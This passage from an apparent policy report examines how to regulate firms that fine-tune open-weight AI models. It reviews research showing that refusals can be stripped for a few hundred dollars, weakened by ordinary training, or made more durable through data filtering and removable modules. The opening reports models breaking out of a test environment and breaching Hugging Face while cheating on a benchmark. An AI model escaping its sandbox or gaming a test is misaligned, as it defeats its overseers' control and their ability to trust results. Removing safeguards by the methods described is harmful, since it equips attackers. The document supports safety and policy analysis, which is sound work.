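An incident in July supports the letter's claim that defenders need open models. According to Axios, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face asked commercial closed models to help analyse the records of the attack, they refused for security reasons, so the company used open models on its own machines instead. A rule that made every modifier restore refusals could obstruct legitimate security work in the same way, unless firms could lift them for customers they had checked.

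The incident shows that an open model was useful for analysing an attack, but not that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. In attacks like GLM-5.3's on Firefox, the attacker only needs to act before the target updates its software, and many hospitals take much longer to do that than a browser does. In biology, as Amodei argued, the delay could be longer still.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel therefore want better preparedness alongside technical safeguards and new standards. Nobody can withdraw the models already released, so preparation is worth paying for even if lawmakers also place duties on developers.

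### The Open-Weight Paradox

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) that restricting open models could reduce safety. If people lose legal access and have no supervised alternative, some will move to informal channels, foreign providers or smuggled chips, where regulators see less. Countries without the chips to train a large model would also lose one of their few ways to have an advanced model they control.

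Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Both cases involve people evading restrictions, but neither involves open weights, so we can't tell from them how many modifiers would operate in secret if the law required a refusal test.

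A table in the paper, condensed here, matches five threats with measures in four layers. Attestation in the table means a signed record from a chip that lets an outsider verify what the chip is running.

| Threat | Chips | Software | Institutions | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that removes safeguards | Records of training runs; limits on work without attestation | Tests before release and after changes | Mandatory attack tests; norms for release | Product liability for those who deploy modified models |
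| Theft of weights or unauthorised distillation | Protected areas that hide the weights | Watermarks and fingerprints | Registers of origin; licences | Intellectual property claims |
| Hidden large-scale use | Attestation; limits on copying | Monitoring of use | Audits and reports | Liability for hosts |
| Evasion of sanctions | Location limits and export checks | None | Export enforcement | Penalties for suppliers and careless cloud companies |
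| Weapons or cyberattacks on a large scale | Limits on work without attestation | Filters and use restrictions | Safety standards; incident reports | Criminal and civil liability |

No single layer covers every case. Liability, for example, can influence a company but does little to deter someone who has no business to lose from misusing a model. Gomes emphasizes chips most, because a person who can remove a model's safeguards still needs hardware to run it.

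His first proposed rule would require chips to keep a signed record of every training run above some amount of computation, set well below the level of frontier models. This doesn't fit his own criticism of the EU's thresholds. He objects that removing safeguards takes so little computation that it falls below any legal threshold, but it would also fall below most thresholds set for the chips. On the cost assumption used earlier for SB 53, the ten-person firm's $1,000 job takes about 10^21 operations. A recording threshold of 10^23 would be a thousandth of California's threshold and still 100 times too high to capture the job.

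Gomes acknowledges that chips without these features will stay in use for years, but answers that governing new chips would still cover a growing share of the total, and that machines without an internet connection could use periodically renewed licences. These answers are reasonable for the next decade, but they change nothing for a firm that rents existing chips this month.

### Export controls and free speech

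Governments can also try to stop powerful models from spreading across borders, as the United States did with closed models in 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Lawfare). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to the availability of comparable models elsewhere.

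Anthropic could obey because the models ran on its own servers. A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model that others have downloaded, and Khawam concludes that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. An earlier American rule, which the government withdrew in May 2025, was consistent with this view. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations, and counted later fine-tuning toward that total, but did not cover published weights.

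Export controls on open models would require developers to check their customers. Just Security says this would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. The controls would do even less about K3.1 Pro, because an American export rule can't stop its Chinese developer from publishing the weights in China.

A law that required permission to publish weights might also conflict with the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The closest precedent is from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to post the source code of a program called Snuffle. According to Lawfare, a panel of federal appeals judges found the code expressive enough for constitutional protection. The full court withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, and the government settled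 before the court could rule. The opinion has no legal force, but other courts have cited it widely.

Weights differ from source code because programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, while nobody can read trillions of numbers and learn what their author thinks. This difference helps the government's case, but no precedent settles it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Where American law allows officials to license speech, they generally have to decide quickly, and applicants can go to court promptly.

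For a firm that teaches its model to attack software for security consultants, a duty to keep the modified weights private would protect the public best, but it is also the duty most open to a constitutional challenge. A duty to check the customers who buy access should be easier to defend because it restricts a service rather than a publication.

### Which modifiers each duty reaches

The main objection to regulating modifiers is that the rules wouldn't reach malicious ones. A person who plans to attack a hospital won't register with a regulator, run a refusal test or send in the score. If only honest firms comply, the law raises their costs without constraining the attacker.

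This is right about malicious modifiers, but many others can cause harm by accident. An honest firm can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to, as the next section explains. It may then publish the weights or sell access to anyone who pays, and an attacker can use the model without having to modify it. A duty to test and filter would remove this source of help even if no attacker obeyed it.

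| Measure | Honest modifier, who would fix a problem | Careless modifier, who doesn't check | Malicious modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier must test and restore safeguards | Reached | Reached if a regulator enforces it | Not reached |
| Original developer must reduce risk before release | Starts with a safer model | Starts with a safer model, but may weaken it | Slowed if the developer withheld a skill or the weights |
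| Host must check models and customers | Reached | Reached | Reached only on hosts that comply |
| Criminal and civil liability | Encourages care | Pays after harm, as far as it can | Reached if investigators identify them |
| Stronger defences | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

The value of the duty on careless firms depends on marginal risk, the harm their models add beyond what people can already do with other tools. An attacker who can download a model that refuses almost nothing, as GLM-5.2 did in SaferAI's tests, gains little from a careless firm's product. The attacker gains more if the firm has added a skill to its model, or if the model is too large for the attacker to run alone. Nobody has measured how many would-be attackers depend on such products. A cheap duty, such as a short refusal test, is therefore easier to justify than an expensive one.

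### Dividing duties along the chain

Hacker and Holweg propose federated compliance, which divides the work between the original developer and the modifier. The developer tests its model under general conditions and publishes the results. The modifier repeats those tests on the changed model, adds tests for its own intended use, and compares its results with the developer's. A problem that appears only in the modifier's results probably came from the modification.

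The proposal would first sort modifications by importance. The European Commission's threshold, a third of the original model's training computation, would remain, but modifiers who stayed below it could also have serious duties. They would have to carry out a consequence scan, a structured review of who might be harmed if the modified model went wrong. A major new risk would make the modification substantial, however little computation it took. Training on carefully selected industrial data would usually count as minor, while training on hate speech or altering the weights to remove refusals would count as substantial.

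Hacker and Holweg propose two tracks to replace the EU's present choice between full provider duties and none. A firm that makes a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. A firm that makes a minor one would only have to do the consequence scan and keep records, and would remain liable for harm under ordinary law.

Liability would fall on whoever caused the harm. The original model's developer would be liable if that model produces the harmful output in a statistically significant share of tests, and the modifier would be liable if only the modified model does. If both contributed, the injured person could claim from either. To allow this comparison, developers could deposit a reference copy of each model in a repository. Hacker and Holweg suggest a new law under which courts would presume that a developer without a deposited copy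 was at fault, unless it showed otherwise. The ten-person firm wouldn't need the repository, because it can download the original.

The plan can miss accidental weakening of a model's refusals. If the firm trained its model on skewed insurance records, a consequence scan should reveal a risk of discrimination, and the modification would count as substantial. But if the firm only taught the model a house style, the scan would probably find nothing alarming, so the modification would count as minor and the firm could release the model without testing it. Yet Fraser and colleagues found that harmless-looking data can weaken refusals substantially, and Hacker and Holweg themselves warn that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model unexpectedly. Adding a short refusal test to the lighter track would close most of this gap with little extra work.

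Their rule on causes also puts a heavy burden on a firm that only removes refusals. The dangerous ability came from the original developer, but the harmful answers appear only after the modification, so the firm alone is liable. With a model like GLM-5.2, which hardly refused anything before modification, much more of the liability would fall on the original developer. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to release models with working safeguards, provided a court can make a foreign developer pay.

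Under this plan, a firm's size would affect only its paperwork. A small firm could use templates, follow an established code of conduct and concentrate on the consequence scan, but it would be as liable as a large company for the harm it caused. The ten-person firm would have little work to do before releasing a minor modification, but liability could bankrupt it if any modification, even a minor one, caused serious harm.

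## What fine-tuning removes and what it adds

How much of this work a ten-person firm should have to do depends on how its fine-tuning can change a model. The firm can remove a model's refusals on purpose, weaken them by accident or teach the model a dangerous skill. Experiments leave little doubt that fine-tuning can easily weaken or remove refusals. The evidence that a small team can add serious new abilities is much weaker, but the most thorough study of this used a model from 2025.

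### Removing refusals on purpose

Removing refusals was already very cheap in 2023. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that less than $0.20 of fine-tuning made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. That model was closed, and the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's customer service for fine-tuning, so OpenAI could at least have inspected the training data or closed the account. No such check is possible with an open-weight model. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes modifying one for under $200, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two standard tests.

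Both sums are well below the ten-person firm's $1,000. But a model that answers every question about weapons is dangerous only if its answers are right, and the models of 2023 were often wrong. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's knowledge as well as its willingness to answer to judge how much removing its refusals matters.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured both knowledge and willingness. They tested ten open-weight models from Meta's Llama-3 family (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family (0.5 billion to 72 billion). To test knowledge, they asked nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. To test willingness, they made 1,111 open-ended requests for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks,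 and an automated judge decided whether each answer complied.

They then defined a model's "effective dangerous capability" as A × C, where A is the share of knowledge questions it gets right and C is the share of dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is the increase in this number after someone removes the safeguards.

On biology, the smallest Llama model got about 55% of the knowledge questions right and the largest about 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores, but it greatly increased the share of dangerous requests the models answered, from below 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95% for the modified ones. If we assume that this share went from 5% to 95% for both the smallest and the largest model, then accuracy multiplied by the share answered would rise by about 0.50 for the smallest (from 0.03 to 0.52) and 0.77 for the largest (from 0.04 to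 0.81).

The measured gap grew with model size in both families. This is the most important result for the dispute over small firms, because the same cheap change raises effective dangerous capability more in a stronger model. A regulator who tested only the released versions would have missed the trend, since that capability stayed roughly constant in those versions as the models got larger.

The measure is crude, however. Each knowledge question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing could get 25% right by guessing, and would score 0.24 if it complied with 95% of requests. Answering an exam question is also very different from helping somebody make a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place, and that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern.

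Fine-tuning the models to remove refusals also lowered their accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. A second method, which edits the weights without any training, left the quality of the answers about the same. A law that identifies modifications by the amount of training involved would not cover this method.

The cost of doing this to the largest models is less certain. On a machine with eight high-end Nvidia chips, the researchers' software could handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, they had to build a separate set-up around a compressed copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly ten times the 300-billion limit, so $1,000 may not be enough for it, even though earlier experiments cost little. A team could avoid this problem by choosing a smaller model that does the team's task nearly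 as well.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026 also describes the safeguards of open-weight models as easier to remove than those of closed ones, and AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. Several recent models refused little to begin with. Safeguards hardly impeded AISI's cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model occasionally refused. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks on software or break into a simulated network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

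### Weakening refusals by accident

Most small firms don't want to remove a model's refusals, but they might do so by accident when they fine-tune it. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on ordinary, harmless examples made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than training on harmful examples. Fraser and colleagues' 2025 experiment had the same result.

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. A model may partly forget its safety training as it learns something else. Being helpful can also conflict with being harmless. If every new training example shows the model doing what the user asked, the training strengthens that habit and gives the model no practice in refusing.

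An honest firm could easily fail to notice that fine-tuning had weakened its model's refusals. If the ten-person firm's training made its model misread insurance claims, customers would complain within days. But they have no reason to ask a claims system about nerve agents, so the weakened refusals could go undetected for as long as the product was on sale.

Such an accident also does more damage when the model knows more. If ordinary training raised the share of dangerous requests a model answers from 5% to 30%, the measure above would rise from 0.03 to 0.17 for a model with 55% accuracy, and from 0.04 to 0.26 for one with 85% accuracy.

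Accidentally removing refusals through fine-tuning matters most when the original developer trained the model to refuse reliably. A firm that starts with such a model can lose many of those refusals, and may feel safer than it should because of the developer's reputation. The loss is much smaller with GLM-5.2, which has almost no refusals to begin with.

### Adding a dangerous ability

Training a model to stop refusing only makes available the capabilities it already has. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years, OpenAI examined whether a determined attacker could go further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

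The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it a good deal further. A million dollars is a third of the ten-person firm's yearly revenue and 1,000 times what it spends on fine-tuning, so the experiment shows what a well-funded small team might do, which is probably more than an ordinary modifier could.

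The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to browse the web and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions in which players break into a deliberately insecure program to find hidden text.

The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model released earlier that year. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

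| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how relevant to biological threats | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
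| Average of four biology tests run with SecureBio | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking competitions | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

The model's biology scores improved substantially during training, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The released model scored almost zero on the long written answers because it always refused. After training, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. It still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where their baseline for published protocols was 54%, even though the researchers had added training data to address that weakness.

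OpenAI sums up its results by saying that the modified model underperformed o3, which is true of its own tests taken together. The two models were about equal on the outside tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It's reasonable to give some extra weight to tests that a company did not design itself. Even so, matching o3 would have left gpt-oss at about the level of a model that OpenAI did not consider High.

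The cyber training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level competitions rose slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error. No model got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses that extra training on hacking did little to fix, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach.

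An attacker can also compensate for a weak model by trying many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on a hospital's live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, because the result contributed to its decision to release the model. It was also unusually well equipped to find a worrying one, since it used its own training methods and could afford a much larger experiment than most outsiders. The researchers list several reasons a real attacker might do better. Their training data were limited and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only simple tools. They also tested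 mostly harmless tasks that stand in for the difficult steps of a real attack.

### Marginal risk

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it considered the marginal risk small. Marginal risk is the risk with the model available minus the risk without it, so a model can be quite dangerous and still have almost no marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already free to download.

On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. The modified gpt-oss was generally the best open model, but only by a little. Even that lead was probably overstated, because the researchers had not given the other models the same malicious training. With it, DeepSeek's model might have caught up.

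How much a new open model adds depends heavily on which models count as already available. If closed models count, a new open model will nearly always seem to add little, because closed models are ahead. But an attacker can use a closed model only through its developer's filters or by finding someone who resells access. If only open models count, the best new release always adds something.

Moonshot appears to have chosen the more lenient comparison for K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Read literally, this aim would let Moonshot publish a model far better at hacking than every other open model, as long as some closed model was better. The company says it went further and removed cyber data from both the general training material and the later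 exercises.

Looking only at marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase. If every new open model scored three points higher than the last on a test of biological weapons knowledge, ten releases would raise the score by 30 points, yet each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also looking at absolute risk, meaning how dangerous a model is regardless of what else exists.

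Small modifiers raise a similar difficulty. Suppose 100 firms each sell a version of K3.1 Pro without refusals. Each can argue that closing it down would achieve nothing because its customers would go to the other 99. If a regulator accepted this argument from all of them, it could never act against any, even though acting against all 100 might make such a service noticeably harder to find. Marginal risk helps in judging whether one release matters, but lawmakers have to consider what happens when everyone in the same position does the same thing.

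### The open models of late 2026

The gpt-oss experiment doesn't settle how dangerous a modified model can be today. Even in August 2025, o3 was not the most worrying model available, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent in July and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. More importantly, attackers now start with much better open models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

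The change is easiest to see in cybersecurity. Lawfare reports that independent evaluators found Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in late January 2026, competitive with the leading closed models on structured security tasks, though worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. One of those closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had come out only about two months earlier.

Six months later the British and American institutes tested its successor, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack against a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, involves about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models had done so in six or seven out of ten.

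From this, UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. No model in OpenAI's 2025 study got through even an easy simulated network unaided. The tests differ, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the results strongly suggest that K3 is better at attacking networks than the models in that study. Real networks are harder in some ways, since the simulation had nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms.

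K3 was still far behind on the hardest work. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. GLM-5.3 has since built working attacks on Firefox, so K3's failure here is a poor guide to what open models as a group can do.

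The institutes tested K3 as Moonshot offered it, a few days before the planned release of the weights. Their results therefore describe the model that modifiers would start from, and the published evaluation includes no version with extra training in hacking. Such training might achieve more with K3 than it did with gpt-oss, because the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss, such as misusing tools and giving up early, are less severe in a model that can sometimes finish a 32-step attack. But K3 is more than 20 times larger than gpt-oss-120b, so training it further costs more, and a small team would have trouble repeating an experiment on OpenAI's scale.

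If Moonshot did remove K3.1 Pro's hacking skills while keeping its general coding ability, a modifier might be able to restore them. The evidence from gpt-oss doesn't settle this for cybersecurity. OpenAI's experience in biology suggests some caution about whether the removal worked. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets used to train gpt-oss by about half, but did not do this for o4-mini, a similar closed model. Yet after both models had been trained not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. Halving some of the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, however, and biology differs from hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill. Only tests of K3.1 Pro before and after further training could show how much skill Moonshot removed and how cheaply a small team could restore it.

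The joint evaluation of K3 covered only cybersecurity. In biology, SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 is some evidence that open models have moved well beyond gpt-oss. But it doesn't show whether a team with $1,000, or even $1 million, could add the practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI's training failed to raise to expert level.

### Attackers in practice

Criminals have started to use open models on a significant scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. In November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) advised organisations on defending themselves against "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that direct an AI model through the stages of an attack. Their makers originally intended them for security professionals who test their clients' defences.

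The frameworks need a model to run on. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to combining the frameworks with cheap, capable open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

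According to the NCSC, the tools exploit familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability. But they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so their marginal risk would be close to zero only on a narrow definition. If a gang could attack ten hospitals a month by hand and 100 with a framework, the expected damage would be ten times as great with no change in the gang's skill. A capability test that measures only the hardest attack a model can carry out would miss this kind of harm.

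Open models make such repetition cheap. AISI estimated from advertised prices that a long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for 11 runs with the Claude models, 21 with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far in each run, but that may not matter to an attacker looking for any one poorly defended target.

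The NCSC also said that the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. But Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

None of this shows that the attackers used modified models. They may not have needed to, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 attempted offensive tasks in government tests without being fine-tuned. A duty on small modifiers would do little to stop the present wave of attacks if most attackers use open models as released, but it could do more if they use versions that somebody else has trained for hacking.

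Wallace and colleagues point to several available "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's R1 models, including one from Perplexity, a well-funded AI search company, one from the makers of Private LLM, an app that runs models on the user's own device, and one from an account called Uncensored AI on Hugging Face. Perplexity mainly aimed to undo Chinese political censorship, which is very different from selling help with weapons, while the description of the Hugging Face version mentions removing refusals in general.

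Wallace and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Falade of WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots that their sellers openly promoted for fraud and other crimes. These cases show that people will pay for a model because it lacks safeguards. We can't tell from them how many people bought access, how much harm the buyers did, or whether the buyers could have done the same with a free model.

The size of the organisations behind these products and attacks is also unknown. Perplexity would fall outside most definitions of a small business, and a state-sponsored group may have a bigger budget than many AI startups. The NCSC's warning, as Martin reports it, gives no figures for the attackers' staff or funding and doesn't distinguish those who modify models from those who only run them. An upload to Hugging Face comes with an account name, which could belong to a student, a ten-person company or part of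 a much larger one. A regulator would have to find out who was behind the account before it could apply a revenue threshold.

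## Whether protection can survive fine-tuning

If a model stayed safe after modification, a regulator would have less reason to find out who had modified it. The ten-person firm could then fine-tune the model freely, and exempting the firm from safety rules would pose little risk to the public.

Researchers have tried three main ways to build a model whose protection survives fine-tuning. The original developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. The developer can also train the model so that its safeguards resist later changes, which researchers call tamper resistance. Or it can confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the network and delete that part before publishing the weights.

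### Leaving dangerous material out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some models, they first removed biology text that might be relevant to weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version discarded everything it flagged, about 8% to 9% of documents. A milder version used a small AI model to identify and keep some flagged documents that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

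The researchers tested the models with fairly harmless questions on subjects related to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and in one format they did no better than chance. They did no worse on unrelated tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added protection after the main training. Researchers put much of their effort into that kind of protection in 2024, but later tests found it less durable, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that hostile fine-tuning still undoes the best versions within dozens of steps.

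In another test, closer to what an honest small firm does, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects did not change, but the protection added after training soon stopped working. A firm that trains a filtered model on insurance claims is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident, although it might still weaken the model's refusals.

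O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. If a chip rents for $4 an hour, a run costs $136, well within the ten-person firm's $1,000, though a larger model would cost more. Good training text is harder to obtain. They say the collection of datasets and tests from which they took their material cost over $200,000 to create, and they suspect that an attacker would need expert help and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars.

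The strength of this result is now disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the filtered models' measured advantage can disappear under a different test, so a regulator shouldn't treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum.

Filtering can also remove part of a document rather than all of it. A history of medicine may contain one dangerous paragraph, and discarding the whole document wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject.

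The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Restoring the lost medical ability took 13 times as much text as it did for a model treated with "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training. The filtered model became slightly worse at biology, but the researchers detected no loss in more distant subjects.

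### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering gives a developer one model with a fixed set of abilities. If a vaccine laboratory needs advanced virology abilities that the general public should not have, the developer has to train two models, which is extremely expensive for frontier models.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed at AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic. For each sensitive subject, they added a module, a small group of extra units, to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the general part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer could delete the module before publishing the weights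 and reserve the complete model for customers it has checked.

Their main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters. It was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as thoroughly as filtering, and general ability stayed close to that of an ordinary model. One training run produced all five versions the researchers compared, while filtering needed five runs.

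A smaller experiment on children's stories illustrates how remaining capability was measured. It treated topics such as alien encounters as "sensitive". A score of 1 meant that a model predicted stories as well as an ordinary model did at the end of its training, and 0.77 meant that it predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 77% of the way through. Scores stay fairly high even for deleted topics, because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English.

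| Method | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable modules | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Further training restored almost everything the unlearned model had lost, but only part of what the other two had lost. Modules did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. With models of 400 million parameters, removed subjects scored 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. Missing labels matter in practice because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly.

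But the attack in the realistic experiments was weak. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens for each subject, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge. When they repeated the experiment with models of up to 5 billion parameters, the larger models fell further behind their unmodified equivalents but still performed better on the removed subjects than the smaller models did. Absolute performance matters more than the gap to a regulator worried about what a model can do.

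Amodei cited this research in Anthropic's July statement as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* is more cautious, saying that the company has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Suppressing a subject during training

The newest experiment combines filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered out the most medical fifth of their training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used part of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

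They then measured how much medical text it took for each model to match one trained without filtering. For models with about a billion parameters, it took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million when they added unlearning after training, and 2.09 million with suppression.

Suppression became much harder to undo as models grew, while filtering became slightly easier to undo. In models with 113 million parameters, restoring the subject took 0.39 million tokens with suppression and 0.13 million with filtering alone. Nobody has shown that either trend continues up to a model like K3.1 Pro, about 3,000 times larger than the largest model tested.

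Suppression had little effect on how well the model predicted general text, but it made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The billion-parameter model's score, where higher is worse, rose by 0.59 on biology questions and 4.09 on medical ones. Filtering alone raised these scores by 0.44 and 1.27.

| Experiment | Largest model | Further training | Ordinary ability lost |
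|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering documents | 6.9 billion parameters | Resisted 305 million tokens, though a later test disputes the advantage | None observed |
| Rathi and Radford, filtering words and phrases | 1.8 billion | Needed 13 times as much as unlearning | A little, in biology |
| Roland and colleagues, removable modules | 5 billion | Resisted about 0.5 million tokens roughly as well as filtering | Little |
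| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1 billion | Restored after 2.09 million tokens | Little in general, more in biology |

The token counts are not directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, while O'Brien and colleagues mainly measured answers to exam questions. A law that required a model to withstand a certain amount of training would also have to specify the test.

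### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model that never learned a subject can still use a document about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the relevant passage with each one. The models trained on filtered data did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

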